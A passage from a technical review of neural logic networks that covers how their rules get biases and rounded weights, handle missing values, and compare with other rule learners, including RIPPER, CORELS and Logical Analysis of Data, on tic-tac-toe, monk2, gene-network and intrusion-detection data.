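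a = (sum of r(x) over the members of the class) / (sum of r(x) over all examples)

Here r(x) is the rule's output for example x without its bias. Suppose a rule returns 1 and 0.9 for two members of the class, 0.6 for an example outside it and 0 for everything else. The bias is then a = 1.9 / 2.5 = 0.76. A plain count would give 2/3, or about 0.67, because it would give the example with output 0.6 the same weight as the other two.

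For the bias o of the class, write s(x) for the output of the class without this bias. Then

o = (sum of 1 − s(x) over the members of the class) / (sum of 1 − s(x) over all examples)

The program sets the biases of the rules first because s(x) depends on them.

The formula for o gives too high a value when the rules are unreliable. Suppose one rule covers 100 examples, 80 of which belong to the class, and leaves another 100 uncovered, 5 of which belong. The rule gets a = 0.8, so s(x) is 0.8 for every covered example, and each still has a weight of 0.2 in the formula for o. The result is o = (80 × 0.2 + 5) / (100 × 0.2 + 100) = 0.175, although only 5 per cent of the uncovered examples belong to the class. If the network's output is read as a probability, it is 3.5 times the true rate for uncovered examples.

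Such errors usually don't change the predicted classes. With several classes, the predicted class is the one with the highest output. With a single class, Perreault and colleagues try cutoffs in steps of 0.01 and use the one with the best score. In the example, covered examples get an output of 1 − 0.825 × 0.2 = 0.835 and uncovered ones get 0.175, so any cutoff between these values separates them.

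The cutoff affects how to read a rule with a low bias. If a = 0.3, o = 0 and the cutoff is 0.5, an example can meet every condition of the rule and still not be placed in the class. When two such rules fire together, the output is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which is above the cutoff, so the example is placed in the class. Neither rule is sufficient by itself, so the reader has to combine them.

A last step removes rules that a broader rule makes redundant. The program deletes a rule if another rule for the same class covers every example the first one covers and has a higher bias. For example, it would delete "heavy green ball" if the list also contains "green ball" and that rule is more reliable. If heavy green balls belong to the class more often than green balls in general, the program keeps the narrower rule because it adds information.

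This test is strict because a single exception keeps a rule in the list. For example, if "heavier than 10.1 kilograms" has a boundary sharpness of 1 and "heavier than 10 kilograms" has a sharpness of 0.5, a 20-kilogram object gets 0.99995 from the first rule and 0.993 from the second. The narrower rule fires slightly more strongly here, so the program does not treat it as redundant. Near-duplicates can therefore remain in the finished list when the rules involve measurements.

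### Missing values

Tables of real data often have missing values. Earlier networks of this kind needed someone to fill them in before training, usually with the average or most common value. Innerebner and colleagues, for example, use each input's mean.

An NLN treats "missing" as one more value of the feature, with its own weight in the small OR gate of each rule. The program rounds all other kinds of weights, but retrains this one together with the biases and boundaries. Perreault and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the missing value is one the rule accepts. If a rule requires "red or green" and the weight for a missing colour is 0.4, an object of unknown colour gets 0.4 for that condition. Yes-or-no features with missing values become features with three values, and measurements with missing values get an extra weight alongside their intervals.

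The interpretation is doubtful when values are missing for a reason. Training uses the class labels of examples with a gap, but not the missing values. Suppose doctors skip a blood test for patients who look healthy. Most patients without a result are then free of the disease, so training pushes the weight towards 0, even if some of the skipped tests would have been abnormal. The weight helps with prediction in that clinic, but it is not the probability of an abnormal result, and it could mislead in a hospital that tests everyone.

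### Accuracy gained and time spent

To test whether the slow rounding is worthwhile, Perreault and colleagues compared the methods on the five data sets where NLNs did best: tic-tac-toe, chess endgames, an artificial problem called monk2, the kidney patients and wines. They ran five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds for each method. The table gives the average F1 scores in per cent.

| Treatment of weights | Tic-tac-toe | Chess | Monk2 | Kidney | Wine | Average |
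|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as fractions | 99.74 | 99.66 | 79.09 | 99.15 | 95.11 | 94.55 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 99.95 | 99.40 | 78.68 | 98.39 | 94.05 | 94.09 |
| Greedy, largest first (standard) | 100 | 99.53 | 81.27 | 98.60 | 94.85 | 94.85 |
| Greedy, smallest first | 100 | 99.49 | 81.67 | 98.68 | 94.62 | 94.89 |
| Additive | 100 | 99.47 | 85.91 | 98.37 | 95.08 | 95.77 |
| Subtractive | 100 | 99.51 | 80.69 | 98.51 | 94.52 | 94.65 |

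Replacing the fractional weights with readable ones using the standard algorithm lowers accuracy by at most 0.55 points on any data set tested, and raises it by about two points on monk2. The effect could be different on data sets where NLNs do badly.

The standard algorithm beats the simple cutoff by 0.76 points on average, close to the one point that Perreault and colleagues report. About two thirds of this gain comes from monk2, and without that data set the gain is 0.3 points. On monk2, the standard deviation across random seeds is 2.6 points for the standard algorithm and 4.5 for the cutoff, so the 2.6-point difference between the two methods' scores there could be chance.

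The additive version's 7.2-point lead on monk2 is too large for that explanation. It may do better because it starts each layer from zero, so stray weights in that layer do not distort the loss when it tests the important ones. On the kidney data, it is level with the cutoff. Perreault and colleagues still used the standard algorithm in their main experiments and judged the difference too small to justify repeating them.

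Rounding at 0.5 takes almost no time. The greedy methods rerun the training data through the network for each weight, so the work grows with the number of weights times the number of examples. For tic-tac-toe, that is 4,865 × 958, or about 4.7 million evaluations of a single example. For the "adult" data set, which uses census records to predict who has a high income, it is 46,913 × 32,561, or about 1.5 billion.

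These figures are approximate. They include the biases, which need no rounding, but tic-tac-toe has only 129 biases. Weights that are already 0 need no evaluation. For each of the other weights, the standard algorithm tests two values, while the additive and subtractive versions test one new value and compare its loss with the best so far, so they need about half as many evaluations.

A computer can process many examples at once, but it has to take the weights one at a time because each decision depends on the previous ones. For the adult data, this can mean tens of thousands of passes through the whole training set. Perreault and colleagues say this step is the main reason an NLN takes much longer than an RRL, and they call it a severe limitation. Some of the work looks avoidable. Changing a condition in one rule leaves the outputs of the other 127 rules unchanged, so a program that stored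 those outputs would recalculate only the changed rule and the final OR gate. Each test would then need much less computation, though the number of tests would stay the same.

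## Tests against known rules, and concepts that need long definitions

Slow rounding is worth the time only if it produces the right rules. Accuracy alone cannot show whether it does, because very different sets of rules can give the same answers. Perreault and colleagues therefore included problems whose labels follow from a known definition, so they could compare the network's learned rules with that definition.

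### Results on eight tables

They ran five-fold cross-validation on eight datasets. Besides tic-tac-toe, monk2 and the kidney patients, these include chess endgames with a king and rook against a king and pawn, chemical measurements of 178 wines, and the "adult" census data. The other two are versions of a balance-scale dataset, where the task is to predict which way the scale tips from the weight on each side and its distance from the pivot. The weights and distances are treated as measurements in one version and as categories in the other.

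Perreault and colleagues compared the NLN with three other models: the RRL, the optimal decision diagram, and XGBoost. An optimal decision diagram is a flowchart of questions in which every path to an answer can be read as a rule. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is too large to read. They included it to show what accuracy is possible without readability.

The table gives the F1 score in per cent, the average number of rules and the average size of a rule. A yes-or-no feature adds 1 to a rule's size, a category adds 1 for each value the rule uses, and a measurement adds 1 for each boundary.

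| Data set | NLN: F1 | NLN: rules × size | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules × size | Diagram: F1 | Diagram: rules × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 × 3.0 | 100 | 313.6 × 2.0 | 83.9 | 29.8 × 4.9 |
| Chess | 99.3 | 9.2 × 5.6 | 99.5 | 461.8 × 1.6 | 97.9 | 18.8 × 4.6 |
| Monk2 | 79.2 | 18.6 × 5.7 | 95.3 | 101.0 × 2.1 | 66.7 | 16.6 × 4.7 |
| Kidney | 98.1 | 6.8 × 2.5 | 98.9 | 35.0 × 1.1 | 97.7 | 3.0 × 1.7 |
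| Wine | 94.4 | 29.4 × 5.5 | 95.6 | 38.6 × 1.1 | 95.9 | 4.2 × 2.3 |
| Adult | 65.4 | 69.2 × 22.5 | 80.3 | 2,855.2 × 4.0 | 60.5 | 5.6 × 2.6 |
| Balance (measurements) | 57.5 | 94.2 × 12.1 | 73.9 | 691.6 × 2.6 | 53.9 | 20.4 × 4.4 |
| Balance (categories) | 53.8 | 71.8 × 5.1 | 78.8 | 169.2 × 1.3 | 53.3 | 22.6 × 4.9 |

XGBoost scored 99.9 on tic-tac-toe, 87.9 on monk2, 98.2 on wine and 70.5 on adult.

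On tic-tac-toe, chess and kidney, the NLN scores within a point of the RRL with between a fifth and a fiftieth as many rules. Its rules are longer, though, so the number of rules understates how much there is to read. Multiplying the number of rules by their size gives a rough count of conditions. On tic-tac-toe, the NLN has 24 conditions and the RRL about 630, and on chess they have 51 and about 720. On wine, the NLN uses about 160 conditions and the RRL about 40, while the decision diagram uses only about 10 and scores higher than both. On adult, the NLN trails in accuracy, and its 69 rules contain more than 1,500 conditions, which is too many to be readable in practice.

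### How many of the true rules the networks found

The NLN found exactly the eight rules of tic-tac-toe in every fold. The RRLs contained six of the eight on average, along with about 300 other rules. The decision diagrams contained none, because all paths through a diagram start from the same question and so include conditions that a win does not require.

However, counting recovered rules can be too strict. In an early test, Perreault and colleagues trained an NLN that found the rules for the three rows and three columns but replaced each diagonal's rule with a different one: IF a diagonal has no O on it, THEN X has won. This rule holds for every finished game, although it sounds wrong. If O had won, its line would include a square on the diagonal. If the game were a draw, the board would be full, so a diagonal without an O would hold three Xs and X would have won. (This kind of rule fails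 for rows, because O can win on a parallel row.) The network would get credit for only six of the eight rules, although its definition is correct for every board in the data.

Monk2 is harder. An example belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. There are 15 ways to choose the two attributes, so the definition has 15 rules. For instance, one rule accepts an example if attributes 1 and 2 have their first value and attributes 3, 4, 5 and 6 do not. Each rule needs all six conditions, since dropping one would let in examples with one or three first values.

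On average, the NLN found 8 of the 15 rules, the decision diagram found 3 and the RRL found none. The NLN also listed about 11 rules that are not part of the definition. Perreault and colleagues report 24 per cent excess rules for the NLN, but that is only the amount by which its average total of 18.6 rules exceeds 15.

The network has room for 128 rules, enough to express this definition, so the shortfall must come from training and rounding. One difficulty is that some of the rules cover very few examples. The attributes each have two, three or four possible values, which makes 432 combinations, and 142 of these belong to the class. One rule covers 24 of them, but three rules cover only 4 each. A gate learns mainly from near misses, so four examples do little to train a rule until most of its six conditions are in place. The rounding method also matters, since the additive version raised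 the score on monk2 to 85.9.

The RRL can score 95.3 without a single true rule because its linear layer can count. Let s be the number of attributes at their first value and p the number of pairs among them, so that p = s(s − 1)/2. Six one-condition rules, each with a weight of 3, and 15 two-condition rules, each with a weight of -2, give the score

3s − 2p − 3.5

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is -3.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -3.5, and it keeps falling as s increases further. It is positive only when s = 2, so these 21 short rules classify monk2 perfectly. No single rule is sufficient for the class, and most count against it when they fire alongside others. The trained RRLs used about 100 rules, but the rules' average size was 2.1, so the models may well work similarly.

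### How large the gap on the census data is

The 15-point gap on the adult dataset is probably exaggerated. In the table, the RRL also beats XGBoost there by almost 10 points, but Wang and colleagues found the two nearly level on the same data, at 80.4 and 80.6. The likely reason is that the scores use different versions of F1.

Wang and colleagues report macro F1, the average F1 score across all classes. When one class is rare, macro F1 is usually higher than the rare class's F1 score. If XGBoost scores 70.5 on people with high incomes and 90.8 on everyone else, its macro F1 is 80.6. Both published figures for XGBoost could therefore reflect similar performance. If the RRL's 80.3 is a macro score and the NLN's 65.4 is not, the real gap is closer to 5 points than to 15. The same mix-up would also inflate the gap on monk2, though by less.

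Perreault and colleagues attribute much of the NLN's trouble to training, including vanishing gradients. They conclude that their training method is not good enough for accurate prediction in general, especially when no short set of rules produced the labels.

A result from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation for the adult table. Their comparison includes Concept Rule Sets, the RRL's predecessor, which has AND and OR layers but no linear layer. It scored 80.95 on adult, slightly more than the RRL, so a linear layer does not seem necessary for good accuracy on this table. The predecessor did far worse on larger tables, scoring 5 on the phone-sensor data and 11 on the Facebook data, where the RRL scored 99 and 90.

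### Stronger predictors than XGBoost

XGBoost is no longer enough to show how well an unreadable model can do. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tables selected from 1,053, found that newer neural networks and foundation models for small tables match or beat boosted trees such as XGBoost. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict the labels of the others, without adjusting its weights.

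These models now outperform other methods by a wide margin. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its slower "Thinking" version leads every model outside its own family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three comparisons out of four. Prior Labs, the company behind these models, describes the successor in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). This model ranks first among 89 methods and beats the best non-foundation model in 96 per cent of comparisons. The top ten now consists entirely of foundation models and systems that automatically tune and combine many models.

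The lead is smaller on less tidy data. Prior Labs also tested the model on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes very large tables, predictions for later dates and predictions for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Carefully tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do best in these three cases.

Foundation models such as TabPFN-3.5 are strongest on tables like adult, which is moderate in size and randomly split. The NLN therefore probably trails the best available model there by more than the 5 points by which it trails XGBoost. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and produces no readable definition, so it is no substitute for an NLN for someone who wants the rules. On tic-tac-toe, it could not improve on the NLN's score.

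### Concepts that an OR of ANDs makes long

Better training would not close every gap, because the models also differ in what they can express. The balance scale compares weight times distance on the left with weight times distance on the right, and Perreault and colleagues note that the RRL's linear layer can represent such numerical comparisons more easily.

All four numbers run from 1 to 5, which gives 625 cases, and the scale balances in 49 of them. No rule can cover two of these 49 cases without also covering a case that does not balance. For example, a rule that accepts left weights of both 2 and 3 must be wrong about at least one of them, because at most one left weight balances the scale for any fixed values of the other three numbers. The same is true of the other three numbers. The definition of "balanced" therefore needs 49 rules, each describing a single case.

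A model cannot learn such rules in cross-validation, because each case occurs only once in the table. When a balanced case is in the test set, the training set has no example of the rule that covers it.

The other two classes allow some generalisation. For example, the scale tips left if the left weight is at least 2, the left distance is at least 3 and the right weight is 1, because the left product is then at least 6 and the right product at most 5. Each side has 52 rules of this kind that cannot be broadened further, and all of them are needed. An exact definition of all three classes therefore takes 153 rules, more than the 128 that the NLN has room for. A network could save about 50 rules by treating one class as the default when no rule fires, but it would still need more than 100. The trained NLNs had 94 and 72 rules.

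With a linear layer, 20 one-condition rules are enough, one for each value of each number. The left product is larger exactly when the logarithms of the two left numbers have a larger sum than those of the two right numbers. Each rule's weight can therefore be the logarithm of the value it tests for, with a minus sign for the right-hand side, and a total close to 0 means "balanced". In the version with categories, the RRL's rules have an average size of 1.3, which suggests that it found something like this, but it still scored only 78.8.

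The other models may be better than their low scores make them look. If F1 is averaged over the three classes, a classifier that gets every tipped scale right but never answers "balanced" scores only 64 per cent. A model could therefore score in the fifties by classifying most tipped scales correctly and almost no balanced ones.

Counting causes the same difficulty in a simpler form. Take the concept "at least five of these ten conditions hold". Any five conditions are enough, but fewer are not, so each group of five needs its own AND. There are 252 such groups, so the full definition contains 1,260 mentions of conditions. An ordinary neuron expresses the concept with ten weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.5, and an English sentence expresses it in a few words. People deliberately write definitions like this. The standard psychiatric criteria for a major depressive episode, for example, require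 at least five of nine symptoms. The "at least M of N" rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from ordinary networks suit such concepts much better than a DNF does.

Parity needs an even longer definition. A string of ten yes-or-no values has odd parity if an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one value changes the answer, so each AND must include all ten values and can cover only one string. Half of the 1,024 strings are odd, so the definition needs 512 ANDs of ten conditions each. A single weighted sum doesn't help, because the answer alternates as the number of "yes" values rises, and the sum can cross a threshold only once. A deeper network of AND and OR gates can compute parity by combining the values one at a time. This takes nine steps of "one or the other but not both", each with two ANDs and an OR, for a total of 27 gates. But the deeper network no longer has the two-layer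 form that lets people read each gate as a rule.

### Concepts that may have no definition

Philosophers have long argued about whether concepts have definitions. The classical theory holds that every complex concept has one, consisting of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). A rounded AND gate with no bias has this form.

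According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the problem with the theory is that philosophers have produced few successful definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's best-known example is the word "game". Many games have winners and opponents, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything, and the card game patience has no opponents. Wittgenstein suggested that games are connected by "family resemblances", overlapping similarities that are each shared by some games but not all.

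According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this idea inspired the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who proposed that people sort things by comparing them with a prototype. A robin resembles the prototype of a bird more closely than a penguin does, so people recognise it as a bird more easily.

This objection is about concepts in people's minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls the building blocks of thoughts. In an NLN, a concept is a set of objects. If the objects differ only in a finite list of yes-or-no conditions, every such set has a DNF, even if its members have nothing in common. For example, X's wins in tic-tac-toe don't all share a square, but eight rules define them exactly. One could in principle define "game" the same way, with one rule for card games, another for ball games and so on.

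Wittgenstein anticipated this reply and dismissed it as playing with words. He compared the concept to a thread of overlapping fibres, and thought it empty to say that the overlapping runs through the whole thread. A list of variants may be correct without explaining why they belong together, and it can't be used to classify a newly invented game. The bias o of an OR gate can allow for unlisted variants, but it represents only how common they are. The list for tic-tac-toe avoids this problem because the board has just eight lines.

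Prototypes raise a more practical difficulty. If something counts as a bird when it has enough typical features, such as feathers, flight, song and small size, then the concept works like "at least five of ten". Its DNF is very long, but a weighted sum expresses it easily. If Rosch is right about everyday categories, many of them will suit the RRL's linear layer better than a list of rules, however well the NLN is trained.

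## Comparison with symbolic rule learning

Programs could learn rules for concepts with short definitions long before anyone trained soft gates. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) traces symbolic rule learning back to the AQ algorithm of 1969. Like an NLN, a symbolic learner produces a list of IF-THEN rules, but each condition is always either fully in a rule or fully out of it. Symbolic learners therefore don't need rounding, but they can't use gradients to find the rules.

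### Building rules step by step

The best-known symbolic learner is RIPPER, which William Cohen introduced in 1995. (JRip is the version in the Weka software package.) RIPPER sets aside a third of the training examples and grows a rule on the rest. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition with the highest information gain:

gain = p₁ × (log₂(p₁/t₁) − log₂(p₀/t₀))

Here t₀ is the number of examples the rule covers before the addition, and p₀ is how many of them belong to the class. After the addition, these numbers are t₁ and p₁.

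Suppose a table describes 100 objects, of which 40 are balls, 30 are green and 50 are heavy. The class is the 16 green balls, 8 of which are heavy. The gain is 27.8 for "green", 21.2 for "ball" and 0 for "heavy". RIPPER adds "green" first and then "ball". The rule now covers nothing outside the class, so RIPPER stops adding conditions.

RIPPER then prunes the rule: it tries deleting conditions from the end and keeps the version that does best on the examples it set aside. It removes all the examples the rule covers and grows a new rule on the rest. It stops when further rules no longer justify their length, then checks whether a replacement for any rule would do better.

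LF1T, which Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama published in 2014, learns rules for how a system changes from one moment to the next, for example which genes in a cell switch each other on. From each observed change, it writes a rule that lists the complete earlier state. It then shortens the rules by merging those that differ in a single condition. If gene 15 switches on when gene 7 is on and gene 10 is off, and also when both are on, the merged rule only requires gene 7 to be on. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) also works from specific to general. It divides the members of the class into groups and gives each group the most specific AND that fits the training data.

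### Searching for the best rules

Other symbolic learners hand the problem to a solver that looks for the best possible answer. Logical Analysis of Data does this with integer programming, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a single rule, let zⱼ be 1 if the rule includes condition j, and let yᵢ be 1 if it covers member i of the class. One way to set up the problem is:

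- Maximise the sum of all yᵢ, the number of members covered.
- For each example outside the class, the zⱼ of the conditions it lacks must add up to at least 1.
- For each member i and each condition j it lacks, yᵢ + zⱼ must be at most 1.

A heavy red ball is outside the class "green ball" and lacks only "green", so the rule must include "green" to exclude it. A light green ball belongs to the class but lacks "heavy", so the rule must leave out "heavy" to cover it. In symbolic rule learning, one such example is enough to settle whether the rule includes a condition, whereas in gradient descent it only moves the condition's weight a little.

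Perreault and colleagues point out that the rule-generating step of Logical Analysis of Data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table.

Optimal decision diagrams also rely on integer programming. The user chooses the shape of the flowchart, and the solver chooses the question at each point to minimise errors on the training data, with a limit on the diagram's complexity. The result is optimal only for that shape and that data, which explains how an "optimal" diagram could score just 84 per cent on tic-tac-toe.

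CORELS finds the best rule list, an ordered series of rules in which the first rule that matches an example decides its class. It scores a list by adding a fixed penalty for each rule to the error rate. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.10. If the first three rules of another list already misclassify 8 per cent of the examples, that list scores at least 0.11 however it continues, because later rules can't reverse earlier decisions. CORELS can then discard every list that starts with those three rules. This strategy, called branch and bound, can prove that a list is optimal without examining all the alternatives. SamRuLe, a method from 2024, searches on a sample of the data and guarantees that the result is close to the best list for the full dataset.

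An optimal list is not necessarily much better than a greedy one. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) notes that when researchers could compute the optimum, greedy methods had often found it or come close.

### Changing all the conditions at once

RIPPER's greedy search needs little computation. Tic-tac-toe has 27 conditions and their negations, so growing a rule of three conditions takes about 160 tests, whereas an exhaustive search would have to test 7.6 trillion possible rules. Its weakness is that RIPPER evaluates each condition only in combination with those already in the rule. Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen warn in *RL-Net* that such methods may overlook good rules.

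Suppose a class contains the objects that are green or balls but not both, and all four combinations of the two properties are equally common. Half of all objects belong to the class, and so do half of the green objects and half of the balls. Each condition alone therefore has a gain of zero. If the table also contains many irrelevant conditions, RIPPER will probably start with one of those.

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a rule together. For example, suppose a single AND gate has weights of 0.2 on "green" and -0.5 on "ball". Averaged over the four kinds of object, the gradient of the squared error is -0.25 for the weight on "green" and 0.01 for the weight on "ball". Training therefore raises the first weight and slightly lowers the second, moving both towards the correct rule, "green and not a ball". "Green" is useful to this gate because the weight on "ball" is already negative.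 With other starting weights, the gate might move towards a worse rule, which is one reason to begin with 128 random rules.

Gradient descent doesn't guarantee an optimal or near-optimal result. An NLN also still uses greedy search at the end, when it rounds its weights one at a time. It avoids the NP-hard search of Logical Analysis of Data only by giving up any proof that its rules are the best.

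### Rules for gene networks

Perreault and colleagues compared the NLN with symbolic learners on Boolean networks, simple models of how genes switch one another on and off. Each gene is either on or off, and fixed rules determine its next state from the current state of all the genes. For example, gene 3 might switch on if gene 4 is off, or if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off. The problem suits an NLN very well because the rules for each gene form a DNF. The data contain no errors.

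The experiments used four published networks that model the cell cycles of mammals (10 genes), fission yeast (10) and budding yeast (12), and flower development in the plant *Arabidopsis* (15). Each network has between 23 and 54 rules. The learners saw between 8 and 80 per cent of all possible states, each with the state that follows it, and had to predict the next state for the rest.

Besides LF1T and JRip, the comparison includes two methods that combine neural networks with logic. NN-LFIT trains an ordinary neural network and then extracts rules that approximate it. D-LFIT stores the rules in the matrices of a specially designed network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where a method exceeded the five-hour time limit.

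| Network | Share of states seen | NLN | NN-LFIT | D-LFIT | LF1T | JRip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 8% | 92.4 | 96.6 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| Mammal | 40% | 100 | 99.9 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| Mammal | 80% | 100 | 99.9 | 82.8 | 91.6 | 74.7 |
| Fission yeast | 8% | 91.6 | 98.8 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Fission yeast | 40% | 100 | 99.9 | 93.1 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Fission yeast | 80% | 100 | 99.9 | 92.9 | 100 | 78.5 |
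| Budding yeast | 8% | 97.0 | – | 72.0 | – | 68.0 |
| Budding yeast | 40% | 100 | – | 70.5 | – | 67.9 |
| Budding yeast | 80% | 100 | – | 76.5 | – | 68.4 |
| *Arabidopsis* | 8% | 100 | – | 84.4 | – | 68.8 |
| *Arabidopsis* | 40% | 100 | – | 88.6 | – | 68.8 |
| *Arabidopsis* | 80% | 100 | – | 89.7 | – | 68.7 |

The NLN makes no errors on any of the four networks when trained on at least 40 per cent of the states. Perreault and colleagues write that the other methods never reach perfect accuracy, even with 80 per cent of the data, but LF1T does reach it on fission yeast. NN-LFIT is better than the NLN on both 10-gene networks when they are trained on only 8 per cent of the states. On fission yeast it still leads at 16 per cent, with 99.8 against 97.7.

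The NLN does worst on the small networks because the same percentage of states gives it far fewer examples. With 10 genes there are 1,024 states, so 8 per cent is about 80 examples, compared with about 2,600 for 15 genes.

Its rules also match the true ones closely, with a few differences. For the mammal network, it left out one rule that two others together cover. For *Arabidopsis*, it found the two rules about genes 7 and 10 from the LF1T example but did not merge them. Its pruning step should have done so, because dropping gene 10 from either rule changes no prediction.

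In a budding yeast example with too little data, the NLN learned one broader rule for gene 9 instead of the two true rules. The broader rule is wrong in 64 of the 4,096 possible states.

The scores of the symbolic learners are harder to trust. JRip does no better with 80 per cent of the states than with 8 per cent, although the data are free of errors and some of the rules have only one condition. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* reports a score of 98.4 per cent for RIPPER on other error-free data generated from short rules. JRip's low scores may therefore be due more to the test setup than to the method's limits.

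LF1T's scores are also puzzling. When it merges two rules, the new rule covers the same states as the old pair, so the original method predicts "off" for every gene in any state it hasn't seen. That would explain why its accuracy stays near 77 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the data, but not how it reaches 100 per cent on unseen states of fission yeast. The scores may come from a later version of LF1T or a different way of scoring it. Perreault and colleagues took some of the figures from a 2022 paper by Gao and others, so not all the methods ran under the same conditions.

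The experiment is good evidence that an NLN can recover a network's rules from part of its behaviour, but weaker evidence that symbolic learners cannot do so.

### Detecting attacks on a computer network

The second comparison uses NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections. The task is to tell attacks from normal traffic using about 40 features of each connection. The training set has 125,973 connections and 23 types of attack. The test set has 22,544 connections and includes 16 types of attack that don't occur in training. Kumar and Das applied Logical Analysis of Data to this dataset in 2023.

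| | Rules | F1 in training | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLN | 24 | 99.7 | 81.4 |
| Logical Analysis of Data | 37 | 95.9 | 84.8 |

The NLN fits the training set better, but Logical Analysis of Data does better on the test set. The test result matters more for security, since attackers keep inventing new methods. Perreault and colleagues suggest that the extra rules in Logical Analysis of Data help it cover unfamiliar attacks. They don't establish whether the NLN overfitted the training data. With one network and one data set, a difference of 3.4 points isn't enough to show which method is better at recognising new attacks.

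The rule counts aren't comparable, as Perreault and colleagues acknowledge. A rule in Logical Analysis of Data is a plain AND, while a single NLN rule can accept several values of a category and several ranges of a measurement. Writing out the 24 NLN rules as plain ANDs could produce many more than 37 rules.

Perreault and colleagues then reused the 24 rules for a harder task, sorting connections into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. They copied every rule for each kind of attack, gave "normal" no rules and a bias of 0.3, pruned the network on the new labels and reset the biases by counting. The remaining 17 rules had an F1 score of 89.0 on the training set and 60.9 on the test set. Part of the drop comes from attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine, which make up 0.8 per cent of the training set but 12 per cent of the test set.

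Rules from RIPPER or Logical Analysis of Data could be reused in the same way, because the procedure involves copying, pruning and counting but no gradient descent. A soft network has an advantage when the old rules need new conditions, because the old rules can serve as starting weights for further training. Perreault and colleagues recommend this as the more thorough approach but did not try it.

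### Accuracy on ordinary tables

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran the broadest recent comparison of the two families. They tested seven published rule learners, but not the NLN, on 42 tabular data sets and gave every method the same tuning budget. The table gives macro F1 for the data sets each method completed.

| Method | How it finds rules | How the rules decide | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
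| RRL | Gradient descent | Weighted sum | 70.0 |
| CLASSY | Greedy search | First rule that fires | 68.6 |
| RIPPER | Greedy search | First rule that fires | 66.6 |
| DR-Net | Gradient descent | Any rule that fires | 66.1 |
| RL-Net | Gradient descent | First rule that fires | 65.9 |
| CORELS | Exact search | First rule that fires | 65.9 |
| NeuRules | Gradient descent | First rule that fires | 65.8 |

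Among the methods that use a single rule for each prediction, the two greedy learners score highest, although most of the differences are small. CORELS is provably optimal for its own objective but scores slightly below RIPPER. The RRL scores highest overall, but it adds up the weights of many rules, which seems to matter more than how it finds them. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez kept the RRL's rules and refitted only their weights, its score rose from 67.0 to 71.3 in a separate test. They found that even random rules with learned weights can beat all the published gradient-trained rule learners they tested.

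The NLN most resembles DR-Net, a 2021 network that also joins its rules with OR. This suggests that the NLN would score close to RIPPER on such tables, but nobody has tested this.

Dierckx and colleagues reached a similar result with RL-Net, their network for learning rule lists. They limited every method to between 2 and 20 rules. RIPPER was usually a little more accurate on the seven tables with two classes, and RL-Net matched it on four of the six tables with more than two classes.

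*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* reports a test in which soft gates did better than RIPPER with little training data. A neural DNF, trained separately on a fifth of each table, was more accurate than RIPPER on 12 of 14 tables and averaged 81.6 per cent against 75.5. More than half of the gap comes from one small hepatitis table, where RIPPER scored only 20.6. Without that table, the averages are 82.5 and 79.7. The test also split every measurement at its median, so RIPPER couldn't choose its own boundaries as it normally does.

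### Wrong labels

Exact rules are fragile when some training labels are wrong. In the integer program above, one green ball labeled "not a green ball" makes the correct rule impossible, because the rule may not cover any example labeled as outside the class. Practical versions therefore allow some exceptions.

An NLN can account for such errors with its biases. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels are wrong at random. With a = 0.75 and a class with o = 0.2, the correct rule gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8 for the objects it covers and 0.2 for all others. These are the true frequencies of the label, so the network can fit the data without adding false conditions.

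Experiments with related methods support the general idea. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, RIPPER fell from 98.4 to 70.3 per cent when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, while the paper's pretrained rule learner fell only from 92.3 to 87.4. RIPPER did better until about 15 per cent of the labels were wrong. *ANDRE* (2026), which trains soft versions of AND and OR with an attention mechanism, could still extract rules on some tasks when up to 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. Perreault and colleagues did not test the NLN this way, and its greedy rounding could bring back some of the sensitivity to wrong labels, because it evaluates each condition by its effect on the training error.

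### Getting the same rules twice

Symbolic search is usually easier to repeat. If an exact learner finishes, it always returns a list with the same best score, though several lists may tie for that score. RIPPER splits its data at random, but anyone who repeats the split gets the same rules.

Networks also depend on their random starting weights. Dierckx and colleagues trained each network ten times on the same data. RL-Net's accuracy varied by up to 10 percentage points between runs, and DR-Net's by up to 35 on a chess dataset, because some runs got stuck with poor rules. Perreault and colleagues found smaller variations in the NLN's scores, but the random start often mattered at least as much as the choice of rounding method. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it gives no reason to prefer that run's rules to another's.

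### Training together with other networks

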